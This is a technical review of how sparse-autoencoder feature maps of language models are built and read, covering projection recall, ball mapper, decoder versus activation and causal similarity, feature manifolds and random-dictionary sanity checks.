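Feature maps probably have low recall too, and it may well be even lower. In the two single-cell datasets that de Bodt and colleagues plotted, the first two principal components accounted for about 49% of the variance after preprocessing. In their 768-dimensional vectors of Wikipedia paragraphs, the first two components accounted for 6.6%. Decoder vectors point in many nearly perpendicular directions, so they are probably more like the paragraph vectors than the cell data, and a plane can preserve less of their structure.

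The most favourable result, that over 90% of page neighbours are of the right type, is harder to transfer to features. A cell type can contain thousands of cells, so replacing one with another rarely matters. Groups of features are often much smaller, like the 17 features for compass directions in GPT-2 Small. If a map replaces ten of a feature's neighbours, most of the replacements may have to come from outside its group. Many features don't belong to a clear group, so their neighbours can't be scored by type.

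Features that belong partly to two groups are also a problem. De Bodt and colleagues plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations and warn that someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between two. Similarly, a feature for legal immunity could land among either the legal features or the medical ones, and its position would not show its connection to the other group.

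### Ball mapper as an alternative to projection

Feature maps seem to be published without a measurement of neighbour recall. The closest thing is a comparison of UMAP with a method called ball mapper in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. Yan, Liu and colleagues built a tool that shows the two side by side for Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 65,000 features for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

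Ball mapper draws a graph instead of placing every feature on the page. It picks a feature as a centre and puts every feature within a chosen radius into that centre's ball. It repeats this with features not yet in any ball until none are left. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature.

For example, suppose five features lie in a plane and point at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. With a radius of 25 degrees and the first centre at 0, the balls are {0, 20}, {20, 40, 60} and {60, 80}. The graph is a chain of three nodes, which matches the arrangement of the features. With a radius of 15 degrees, the graph would have five separate nodes, and with a radius of 90 degrees, it would have only one.

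Whether a feature belongs to a ball depends on distances in the original space, so errors in a two-dimensional layout cannot affect it. Yan and colleagues describe three features related to music albums that are all in the same node. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP plot distorts their closeness. This shows that such distortion occurs in a real dictionary, but one example can't show how common it is.

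They also found that UMAP showed two main clusters in the middle layers, while ball mapper showed several smaller ones. This difference doesn't show which picture is better, since the number of groups in a ball mapper graph depends on the radius.

The radius is the main source of distortion. Two features in the same ball are both close to its centre but not necessarily to each other, and with a radius of 60 degrees they could be up to 120 degrees apart. Yan and colleagues traced a path of overlapping balls from computer science to mathematics, but the two ends of such a path can be nearly perpendicular, as in the example above. The result can also change with the choice of centres.

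By default, the tool sets the radius at a bend in the distribution of all pairwise cosine distances, then shrinks it by 10% at a time until no node holds more than five features. If the radius starts at a cosine distance of 0.7, five such steps reduce it to 0.41, which raises the minimum cosine similarity for joining a ball from 0.3 to 0.59. A group of 17 compass features would need at least four nodes, however similar the features were. Users can change the five-feature limit, but a reader who sees only the finished graph could mistake the four nodes for four different topics.

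The tool also shows only part of each dictionary. It starts from a list of concepts, such as animals and foods, and selects features whose written descriptions are similar enough to one of them. Both views therefore omit neighbours with poor or unexpected descriptions. Measuring recall would require the whole dictionary. This would not be difficult, because an ordinary computer can calculate the cosines between all pairs of 16,384 features in seconds.

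### What readers conclude from the plots

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) covers 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contained such plots. Of these papers, 65% compared several clusters, 48% gave a meaning to regions or directions of the plot, and only 11% compared individual points. Readers of these plots thus mostly use the large-scale layout, which t-SNE and UMAP preserve least well.

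These percentages are not error rates, because most of the papers used PCA, where axes and distances do have some meaning. But Cashman and colleagues found that authors commonly interpreted distances between clusters even when the method did not preserve them. Some authors also treated the four quadrants of a plot as four clusters. Many used a plot as an informal test, taking visible separation as proof that groups differ in the original data. Papers often left out settings such as the perplexity, so readers could not tell whether the authors had picked the plot that best suited their hypothesis.

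Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and sorted what people do with projections into seven tasks. They then used earlier experiments to judge which of these tasks suit t-SNE and UMAP. The middle column gives the equivalent for a feature map:

| Task | On a feature map | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Looking for features like a chosen one | Yes |
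| Finding outliers | Looking for features unlike the rest | Yes |
| Finding clusters | Spotting a group of features | Yes |
| Comparing distances between points | Judging how similar two features are | No |
| Judging the separation of classes | Judging how distinct two coloured groups are | No |
| Comparing distances between clusters | Judging which topics are related | No |
| Comparing densities | Judging how similar the features in a group are | No |

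"Suitable" here means that the method preserves the relevant structure comparatively well. A recall of 15–40% is much better than a two-dimensional PCA plot achieves, but most of the nearest points on the page are still not the true nearest neighbours. The verdict on outliers also looks too favourable, given the proof and experiments by Bergam and colleagues in which t-SNE hid them.

The choice of method went unexplained in 44% of the papers. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use projections and eight who study them. Several of the users thought reviewers would not criticise them for using t-SNE or UMAP. Jeon and colleagues attribute the misuse mainly to limited knowledge of the methods, and find that years of papers warning about it have done little to help.

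Both studies examine what people write about plots but do not test what people see in them. De Bodt and colleagues report that tests of readers are rare. Among the few they cite, a 2025 study by Doh and colleagues found that people prefer eye-catching plots, and that how eye-catching a plot is depends partly on how clearly its classes separate. People could therefore favour UMAP's compact islands whether or not they are accurate. None of these studies tested people on feature maps.

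Misreadings can also have consequences outside research. A project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), the plot's clusters looked well defined but were an artefact of the method.

Instructions for readers can also overstate how reliable a plot is. *Ptolemy* (2026), a system that maps the steps of data analyses, includes a guide to reading its UMAP plot. The guide sensibly warns against measuring distances between distant points and says that the axes have no meaning. But it calls closeness on the page reliable because UMAP is designed to preserve local neighbourhoods. The recall figures from genomics show how far a UMAP plot can fall short of that aim.

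### Checking a map against the original vectors

The simplest check is to list a feature's neighbours from the original space next to the map. UMAP's neighbour graph already contains these neighbours. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) points out that analysts usually set the graph aside once they have the plot, and argues for keeping it as a tool in its own right. For a feature map, the list should include the cosine similarities, because the graph's edge weights don't show how close the neighbours are.

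Rerunning the projection with other random seeds and settings shows which patterns depend on a particular run. Chari and Pachter found that changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 could make a group of cells seem to appear in one condition but not another. If two features are close together in only three of ten runs, their closeness in any one run means little.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Runs with the same settings fit nearly the same neighbour graph, so they may all repeat the same mistake. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, which draws on more than a million projections, found that some were extremely stable even though they were fitting noise. One of its remedies is to change the data points slightly before each run. For a feature map, this would mean adding a little noise to the decoder vectors and seeing which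 neighbours stay together.

Recall can also vary widely within a map, so an average may hide regions where it is low. Colouring each point by its own recall would show them. Biologists already have similar tools. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a method that flags cells with doubtful positions, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents software that displays local distortion on the plot.

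A low recall is a good reason not to trust a feature's position, but it doesn't mean that a better flat map exists, since the best achievable recall is usually unknown. A high recall means that the map places a feature close to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, but those neighbours may not be very similar to it. For example, a feature whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.12 can still have a recall of 1. A second copy of the map, coloured by each feature's highest cosine similarity to any other feature, would reveal such cases.

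## Proofs about similar directions and shared function

The second inference, that features with similar directions share a function, could be wrong even if a map placed every feature correctly. Bricken and colleagues gave the best argument for it when they tried to explain why related features cluster.

### Why features with similar jobs might have similar directions

Bricken and colleagues give the example of a group of features that are active on full stops in somewhat different contexts. The token after a full stop usually starts with a space and a capital letter, so these features should all raise the scores of such tokens. Similar predictions probably require similar neuron activations, and a feature's decoder vector describes the activations it contributes. Training should therefore give these features similar directions. They also conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return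 an ideal set of features, many of them in tight groups, and that a smaller dictionary covers each group with fewer, less specific features.

The argument assumes that a model has roughly one way to produce a given output. If later layers respond similarly to two very different directions, features with the same function could point in either direction. The argument also assumes that the dictionary finds the directions the model uses.

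Even if both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that features with the same function have similar directions. Someone reading a map needs to know whether features with similar directions have the same function. If one pair of features in 1,000 shares a function, and 90% of those pairs have a cosine above 0.5, it takes only 0.1% of the other pairs exceeding 0.5 for some other reason to leave fewer than half of the close pairs sharing a function. The compass features in GPT-2 Small, for example, are close because of the model's input.

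### A score for each kind of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues make the question precise by giving each of their three senses of "similar" a score. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the two decoder vectors. Activation similarity compares how active the two features are over many inputs:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. If one feature has activations of 2, 1, 0 and 0 on four tokens and the other has 1, 0, 2 and 0, the average product is 0.5 and both average squares are 1.25, so the score is 0.4. The score can't be negative because activations are always zero or positive.

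Causal similarity compares what happens when each feature is missing. Let $R(x)$ be the output that the later layers produce from activation vector $x$, such as the scores of all possible next tokens. Removing feature $j$ changes that output by

$$e_j(x) = R\big(x - f_j(x)\, d_j\big) - R(x)$$

and the score is

$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j \rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k \rVert^2}}$$

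This is 1 if removing one feature changes the output in the same way as removing the other on every input, apart from a constant factor, and −1 if the two changes are always opposite.

### Identical directions, separate inputs

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small examples to prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can be at opposite extremes, even when the dictionary reconstructs every activation vector exactly.

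In the first example, every activation vector is a multiple $z$ of a single direction $g$. One feature is active when $z$ is at most 2, and the other is active when $z$ is larger. Both features have decoder vector $g$, and each has activation $z$ when active, so the active feature reconstructs the vector exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.

In the second, every activation vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One feature contributes $z g_1$ and the other $z g_2$. The two features are always active together and with equal strength, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 0.

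The proof doesn't ask whether an encoder could compute these activations. A ReLU encoder could not produce the first feature of the first example, whose activation rises with $z$ and then drops to zero. But a slightly richer example does work. Let $x = zg + sh$, where $h$ is perpendicular to $g$, $z$ lies between 0 and 2, and $s$ is 1 in English text and −1 in French text. Then take

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((g + h)\cdot x - 1\big), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((g - h)\cdot x - 1\big)$$

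In English text, $f_1 = z$ and $f_2 = 0$, while in French text $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = z$. Both features can have decoder vector $g$, with two further features reconstructing the language part $sh$. Their encoder vectors, $g + h$ and $g - h$, are perpendicular even though their decoder vectors are identical.

A trained dictionary is more likely to contain this kind of pair than the perpendicular one. The usual sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations. The perpendicular pair adds $2z$ to the penalty on every input, whereas one feature pointing along $g_1 + g_2$ could replace both and add only about $1.41z$, so the penalty favours merging them. The English and French features are never active together, so they add exactly as much as a single feature would, and the penalty does not favour merging them.

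Suvorikova and colleagues use the same construction to model feature splitting. Suppose four narrow features replace a broad one. They share its decoder vector, are active on separate inputs, and each account for a quarter of its average squared activation. Each then has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with the broad feature and 0 with the other three narrow ones. All five would appear at the same point on a feature map.

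### What later layers do to the angle

The relation between direction and effect is simplest when the later layers are linear, so that $R(x) = Jx$ plus a constant, for some matrix $J$. Removing feature $j$ then changes the output by $-f_j\, J d_j$. In the formula for causal similarity, the activations separate from the directions:

$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k) \times \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

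So causal similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine of the decoder vectors after the later layers have transformed them. The cosine of the original decoder vectors matters only as far as $J$ preserves angles.

The decoder vectors $(\sqrt{0.9}, \sqrt{0.1})$ and $(\sqrt{0.9}, -\sqrt{0.1})$ have a cosine of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Suppose the later layers shrink the first coordinate tenfold and leave the second unchanged. The dot product becomes $0.009 - 0.1 = -0.091$, and each vector has a squared length of $0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109$, so the cosine of the output effects is about −0.83. The two features are close neighbours by ordinary standards, but each largely undoes the other's effect on the output.

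This happens because close vectors consist of a long part that they share and a short part in which they differ. The output effects point in broadly the same direction only if the shared part is still the longer one after the later layers have acted. For a decoder cosine of $c$, the shared part starts out $\sqrt{(1+c)/(1-c)}$ times as long as the differing part, and shrinking it by that factor relative to the differing part brings the cosine of the effects down to zero:

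| Decoder cosine | Relative shrinkage that makes the effects perpendicular |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 0.8 | 3 times |
| 0.95 | 6.2 times |
| 0.98 | 9.9 times |

The table also shows that if the later layers never stretch one direction more than three times as much as another, two features with a decoder cosine above 0.8 can't have opposed effects. At a cosine of 0.3, which some nearest neighbours have, even mildly uneven stretching can make their effects opposed. If the later layers completely remove the part the two directions share, features with any cosine below 1 can have opposed effects. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this last case, in which the effects are exactly opposite.

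These are worst cases, because the example uses a $J$ chosen to suit the pair. If the stretching were unrelated to which features were close, the shared and differing parts would usually shrink by similar amounts, and the decoder cosine would be a fair guide. The proofs show that opposed effects are possible, but not how common they are.

The sparsity penalty can produce such a pair without anyone designing it. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for animals and another for dogs, with perpendicular decoder vectors, and both are active in text about dogs. In a second dictionary, the animal feature stays off in text about dogs, and the dog feature adds both directions. Researchers call this absorption. If the animal part is twice as large as the dog part, the penalty in text about dogs falls from 3 to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ per unit of dog activation, so training favours the second arrangement.

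The two dictionaries' dog features are active on exactly the same texts, with activations in a fixed ratio, and would probably get the same label. Their decoder cosine is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. Suppose the animal direction raises the score of the token "cat" by 1 per unit and the dog direction lowers it by the same amount. Then the first dictionary's dog feature lowers the score of "cat", while the second's raises it by $(2 - 1)/\sqrt{5}$ per unit. If that score is the output of interest, the causal similarity of the two features is −1.

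Very different directions can also have the same effect. If the output is a single score equal to the sum of two coordinates, the perpendicular vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both raise it by 1. If two features with these directions are always active in proportion to each other, their causal similarity is 1, but a map of decoder vectors need not place them near each other. Bricken and colleagues' argument leaves out this possibility. The effects are identical only if the difference between the two vectors has no effect on the later layers' output. They can still be similar if the later layers stretch some directions more than others. If one direction can be stretched ten times as much as another, perpendicular vectors can have effects with a cosine of up to 0.98.

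The later layers of real networks are not linear, so the factorisation is only approximate for deep models. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error using the curvature of $R$ and the size of the features' activations. If curvature accounts for at most 5% of each feature's effect, the linear version of the score is off by at most 0.2. At 50%, the bound is 2, which does not exclude any possible score. The approximation therefore works best for features that contribute little to the activation vector, and worst for the strongly active features that people most want to understand.

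### Dictionaries retrained from different starting points

Suvorikova and colleagues also compared trained dictionaries, but by activation similarity rather than causal similarity. They used four small language models: TinyStories-1M, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. For each combination of model and dictionary size, they trained five dictionaries on the same data with different random starting values, 35 in total.

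They compared each pair of dictionaries with optimal transport, which finds the way to move material from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Each feature holds a weight proportional to its average squared activation. Moving weight from feature $j$ in one dictionary to feature $k$ in the other carries a penalty of $2(1 - \rho(j,k))$ per unit, so the penalty is small when the two features have similar activations. A feature can divide its weight among several counterparts, so the method can handle features that have split.

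The smallest model, whose dictionaries have 64 features each, gives the clearest comparison of the two scores. Only about 1% of its features had a counterpart in another dictionary with a decoder cosine of 0.7 or above, while 29–31% had one with an activation similarity of 0.7 or above.

Part of this gap comes from different chance levels. These dictionaries activate 16 of their 64 features at a time, so a typical feature is active on about a quarter of tokens. Two unrelated on-off features with that frequency have an expected activation similarity of 0.25, while unrelated decoder vectors have an expected cosine of 0. When Suvorikova and colleagues paired the features one to one, the average was 0.57 for activation similarity but 0.48 for ordinary correlation, which removes the chance overlap. The average decoder cosine was 0.41, so the average scores differ less than the shares above 0.7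 suggest. These averages don't show whether each feature has the same partner under both scores.

In the three larger models, most of the mismatch came from weakly active features. The features holding about half of the total weight accounted for only 16–29% of the transport cost, while those holding the last tenth accounted for 28–40%. The first group is tiny, with 6 to 11 features out of thousands in GPT-2 Small, often for punctuation and common function words. The usual feature map gives every feature one point regardless of its weight, so a large majority of its points represent features outside the group that retraining reproduces best.

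A drawback of activation similarity is that, unlike decoder cosine, it depends on the texts. For the smallest model, the average transport cost between the same dictionaries was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was not consistent in the larger models. But any statement that two features are active on the same inputs needs to specify which inputs.

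### What counts as the same effect

If two features are never active together, their causal similarity is exactly 0, because at least one of $e_j$ and $e_k$ is zero on every input. This holds however complicated the later layers are, and it is a surprising property for what looks like the right definition of shared function. The English and French features in the earlier example have a causal similarity of 0, even though their decoder vectors are identical and would push the output in the same way. The four narrow features that replaced a broad one would also have a causal similarity of 0 with one another.

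With a linear readout, the cosine of $Jd_j$ and $Jd_k$ captures what the causal score misses, because it compares the two pushes without asking when they happen:

| Pair of features | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity | Cosine of the pushes | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical vectors, never active together | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Worked example, always active in proportion | 0.8 | 1 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
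| Worked example, partly active together | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.83 | −0.42 |
| Perpendicular vectors, readout adds coordinates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Causal similarity is the column to use for checking whether two features do the same thing to the same texts, but choosing a feature to steer with requires the cosine of the pushes, because steering forces a feature on where it would normally be off. In a nonlinear model, that cosine can change from one text to another, so a push that works in one context may do something else in the next.

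The choice of output matters too. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting values. One pair of features had an activation correlation of 0.98. Both respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that follows. But their logit weights were negatively correlated. Only the full stop had a large weight in both models. The other weights had small effects on tokens that were probably implausible anyway, but there were enough of them to dominate the correlation.

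To get closer to what the features contribute, Bricken and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation at a token by its logit weight for the token that came next. By this measure, features that were active on the same tokens also tended to help predict the same tokens. Causal similarity computed from raw scores for the whole vocabulary would have the same problem as the logit weights, but computing it from probabilities would give implausible tokens much less influence.

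### Decoder cosine as a measure of redundancy

Zhang and Wang defend decoder cosine as the right way to find redundant features, meaning different features in a dictionary that encode the same concept. They count a pair as redundant if the cosine is at least 0.7. They are arguing against using the cosine between encoder vectors, so their position does not directly contradict what Suvorikova and colleagues prove.

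They argue that the encoder only determines when a feature is active, while the decoder determines what it represents. They add that sparsity already prevents redundant encoders. If two features had the same encoder, they would always be equally active, and training could replace them with a single feature whose decoder vector is the sum of their decoder vectors.

The second point is weaker than it looks. If two features both have activation $z$, and their decoder vectors have length one and cosine $c$, merging them reduces the penalty from $2z$ to $\sqrt{2 + 2c}\,z$. The reduction is 29% when the vectors are perpendicular, 8% at a cosine of 0.7 and zero when they are identical. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore gives the least reason to merge features whose decoders are most similar. Merging does help in designs that allow only $k$ active features, because it frees a place for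 another feature. In Zhang and Wang's data, 29.9% of pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 were active at nearly the same positions.

They also tested whether decoder cosine is related to meaning. They compared it with the similarity of the features' written explanations for 95,206 pairs of features from 136 dictionaries. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.42, and positive in 130 of the 136. But these explanations describe the texts on which the features were active, so the test concerns the features' inputs, not their effects.

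The positions at which features were active show how much a high decoder cosine leaves open:

| Where the two features are active | Decoder cosine 0.7 or above | Matched pairs below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate positions | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| One mostly inside the other | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Nearly the same positions | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Features with similar decoder directions are far more likely to be active together, so decoder cosine is evidence about activation. But about a fifth of the close pairs are hardly ever active together, the situation described in the first half of Suvorikova and colleagues' proof.

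Zhang and Wang describe some of these pairs as sharding, where the dictionary has split one concept into features that are active in separate contexts but add nearly the same thing. In their main example, from a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". The two features have a decoder cosine of 0.74 and an encoder cosine of 0.21. In a sample of text, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common.

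Zhang and Wang compared the two features' effects by pushing the activation vector an equal distance along each decoder vector at the end of 18 short prompts, such as "Her stated", where neither feature was naturally active. The score for "aim" as the next token rose by 0.56 on average for one feature and 0.61 for the other, compared with about 0.11 for two control features with unrelated directions. Across the 18 prompts, the changes produced by the two original features had a cosine of 0.94.

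That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers the score of only one token, which Zhang and Wang had picked out in an exploratory search. Any two features that raised this score by a fairly steady amount would have a cosine near 1. The comparison with the controls is better evidence that the two features' effects have something in common.

The same pair would have almost no causal similarity. If both features are about equally strong whenever they are active, their activation similarity is about $7/\sqrt{316 \times 57} \approx 0.05$, and with a linear readout their causal similarity can't exceed that. Zhang and Wang would count the pair as redundant, while the two features would be almost entirely different under a transport comparison based on activations. Both results are reasonable because the aims differ. Zhang and Wang want each concept to have one feature, so they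 count it as a fault in the dictionary when a concept is split across features for different contexts. Suvorikova and colleagues want to know which features can stand in for each other on actual inputs, and the features in this pair can't do that.

The proofs by Suvorikova and colleagues do conflict with a narrower claim by Zhang and Wang, that decoder cosine "directly measures semantic redundancy". This claim assumes that features with similar directions have the same effect on the model. The proofs show that decoder vectors alone can't establish this. At Zhang and Wang's threshold of 0.7, two features have opposed effects if later layers shrink the part their directions share about 2.4 times more than the part that differs. Zhang and Wang partly concede the point elsewhere, when they say that causal use also depends on how later layers use the features.

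In another of their pairs, one feature is active on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the features were never active at the same position in a fresh sample of text. Although both respond to third-person pronouns, they may not be redundant, because English verbs depend on the distinction between them, as in "they are" and "she is". If later layers use these features to choose the verb form, the small difference between their directions would matter more than the large part they share. Zhang and Wang did not intervene on this pair, so its effect on verbs is unknown.

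## Experiments with known shapes, random dictionaries and retraining

Nobody knows in advance which of a language model's features should be neighbours. Researchers can avoid this problem by training dictionaries on artificial data whose structure they chose, or by making part of the dictionary or the model random, so that any pattern in that part does not come from training. They can also retrain a dictionary and check whether the same features appear again.

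### Features that divide up a circle

Some concepts, such as temperature or the time of year, vary continuously, and their activation vectors may lie along a manifold, a curved shape with only a few dimensions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested a simple case by training dictionaries on points from a circle. In dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature was active on one arc of the circle, and the decoder vectors pointed outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

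The sparsity penalty gives a dictionary a reason to add spokes. A point that lies exactly on a spoke needs one feature with an activation of 1. A point halfway between two spokes needs both, and if $n$ spokes are evenly spaced, rebuilding it exactly takes a total activation of $1/\cos(180°/n)$:

| Features | Angle between neighbours | Cosine between neighbours | Total activation at a halfway point |
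|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | 1.01 |

Nearest neighbours in the dictionary of 24 belong together only as adjacent pieces of one continuous quantity. Where one piece ends and the next begins depends on how many features the dictionary has. Features on opposite sides of the circle are also pieces of this quantity, but their cosine is −1. Each feature has a cosine of at least 0.5 with only 8 of the other 23, so a neighbour list would miss most of the circle.

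Michaud and colleagues worried that a common manifold could use up features that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts, because most of its features went to a single manifold. On a map, that manifold would look like a very large, detailed topic.

The crowding stopped early when the points' distance from the centre also varied, from 0.5 to 2. The dictionaries then used only about two features per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. This is plausibly because each feature's threshold is fixed. A feature with a threshold of about 0.97 would be active within 15 degrees of its direction for points at a distance of 1, within 61 degrees at a distance of 2, and never at a distance of 0.5.

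Real manifolds probably do vary in this way. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposes that a concept's vector gets longer as the concept becomes more intense, so each point on a manifold extends into a ray. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against large-scale crowding.

If features crowded onto manifolds in real dictionaries, many should have a nearest neighbour with a cosine close to 1. Michaud and colleagues found little sign of this in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Nearest-neighbour cosines were well above those of random directions, but few were extremely high. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a nearest neighbour above 0.97. In the one they examined, which had about 262,000 features, every live feature with a neighbour that close was paired with a dead one, which never activated in more than 250 million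 tokens. The closest pairs on a map may therefore be leftovers from training, which is another reason to remove dead features before making the map.

By contrast, a substantial share of the features in a 7,680-feature dictionary for InceptionV1 had a nearest neighbour at very high cosine similarity. These close pairs could be pieces of manifolds, but they could also be duplicates, which the sparsity penalty does not discourage. It would help to check whether both features in a pair are active on the same images, as duplicates would be, or on neighbouring ranges of some quantity.

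### Three ways to cover a shape

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved from one circle to a mixture of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. They placed each shape at a random orientation in a space of 128 dimensions. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a trace of noise. They then trained dictionaries of 512 features that allowed between 3 and 25 features to be active at once, and found three ways in which features can cover a shape:

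| | How the features cover the shape | When they are active |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | A small, fixed set acts as coordinate axes for the whole shape | Together, on every point |
| Shattering | Each feature covers its own patch | Almost never together |
| Dilution | Many overlapping features cover each patch | Together on some patches but not others |

Compact capture worked best with about four active features, and allowing many more led to dilution.

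In all three cases, related features can have a low decoder cosine. Coordinate axes can be perpendicular, so features that jointly describe a shape may have a cosine of 0. Features for different patches can also point in very different directions, as on the circle. The features that describe one concept may therefore be scattered across a feature map.

To see how real dictionaries behave, Bhalla and colleagues collected activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. Many formed smooth curves or surfaces. Moving an activation vector along one of these shapes, for example from the average position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, smoothly changed the model's next-token probabilities, so the shapes affect the output.

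The dictionaries for this layer mostly diluted the shapes. Adding features kept improving the rebuilt shape well beyond the number of dimensions it occupies. Among the features for calendar years, some followed the final digit, so they became active every ten years, while others followed the decade.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes a feature for cold weather at one end of the temperature manifold and one for extreme heat at the other. Someone looking at a map might think they are separate topics. This could also partly explain why pairs of opposite concepts in Gemma-2-2B were hardly closer than random pairs.

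### Grouping features by when they are active

Maps based on co-activation have the opposite weakness, because features for different patches of a manifold may hardly ever be active together. Suppose a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature are each active on 1% of tokens. If they were unrelated, they would be active together on about 100 tokens in a million. If they are never active together, their correlation is still only about −0.01, which looks like no relation.

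Bhalla and colleagues dealt with this by using an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It assigns each feature a value $s_i$ of 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and gives each combination of values the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features after taking all the others into account, so two features that merely tend to be active alongside the same third feature need not have a strong coupling.

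With only two features, the coupling has a simple formula:

$$J = \frac{1}{4} \log \frac{P(\text{both})\, P(\text{neither})}{P(\text{only the first})\, P(\text{only the second})}$$

As the probability of both being active approaches zero, $J$ becomes a large negative number. The Monday and Tuesday features would therefore have a strong coupling despite their negligible correlation. However, the method needs enough data to distinguish features that exclude each other from features that are simply rare. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign, so a group can contain both features that are active together and features that exclude each other.

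In the artificial data, the groups matched the known shapes most clearly when the dictionary allowed roughly 8 to 16 active features. The Llama experiment compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature is active given that another is) separated the three concepts. Decoder cosine and the ordinary correlation of activations did not.

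The nine hand-picked features show that decoder cosine can fail for concepts with a clear shape, but they are too few to show how often. When applied to a whole dictionary, without concepts chosen in advance, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for measurement error and imprecision in science. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things, which makes the couplings less distinct.

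### The order of the weekdays

A neighbourhood can contain the right features but leave out the most informative part of their arrangement. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week lie on a circle. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the important part of this finding is that the days are in order, not that they have high cosine similarities.

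If seven weekday vectors were evenly spaced around a circle, adjacent days would have a cosine of 0.62, days two apart −0.22 and days three apart −0.90. The vectors may also share a direction for weekdays in general. If that shared direction accounted for half of each vector's squared length, the cosines would rise to 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, and all seven days could appear in one another's neighbourhoods.

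If the days were in a random order around the same circle, the group would have the same members, the same set of cosines and the same label, "days of the week". But Monday's closest neighbours might be Thursday and Saturday, and the model could no longer count forward through the week by moving steadily around the circle. The label doesn't show which order the days are in, but comparing all seven neighbour lists, with their cosines, could reveal it if the differences were large enough.

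The days of the week could appear in the correct order around a circle without the model representing a continuous week. Anthropic suggests checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, the points between the days also have a meaning, and it makes more sense to treat the circle as one object than as seven separate features.

Apollo Research also argues that UMAP plots of features would look random if lists of features and their activations explained everything important. The structure in these plots is weaker evidence than the weekday circle, because UMAP can make random points look structured. Features that are active on similar inputs may also have similar directions without forming an ordered shape such as a circle.

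### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary with random directions shows what an interpretability method finds when the directions contain no information. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several such dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version they froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values while the encoder learned, and in another they froze the encoder vectors instead. In a third, the decoder vectors could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

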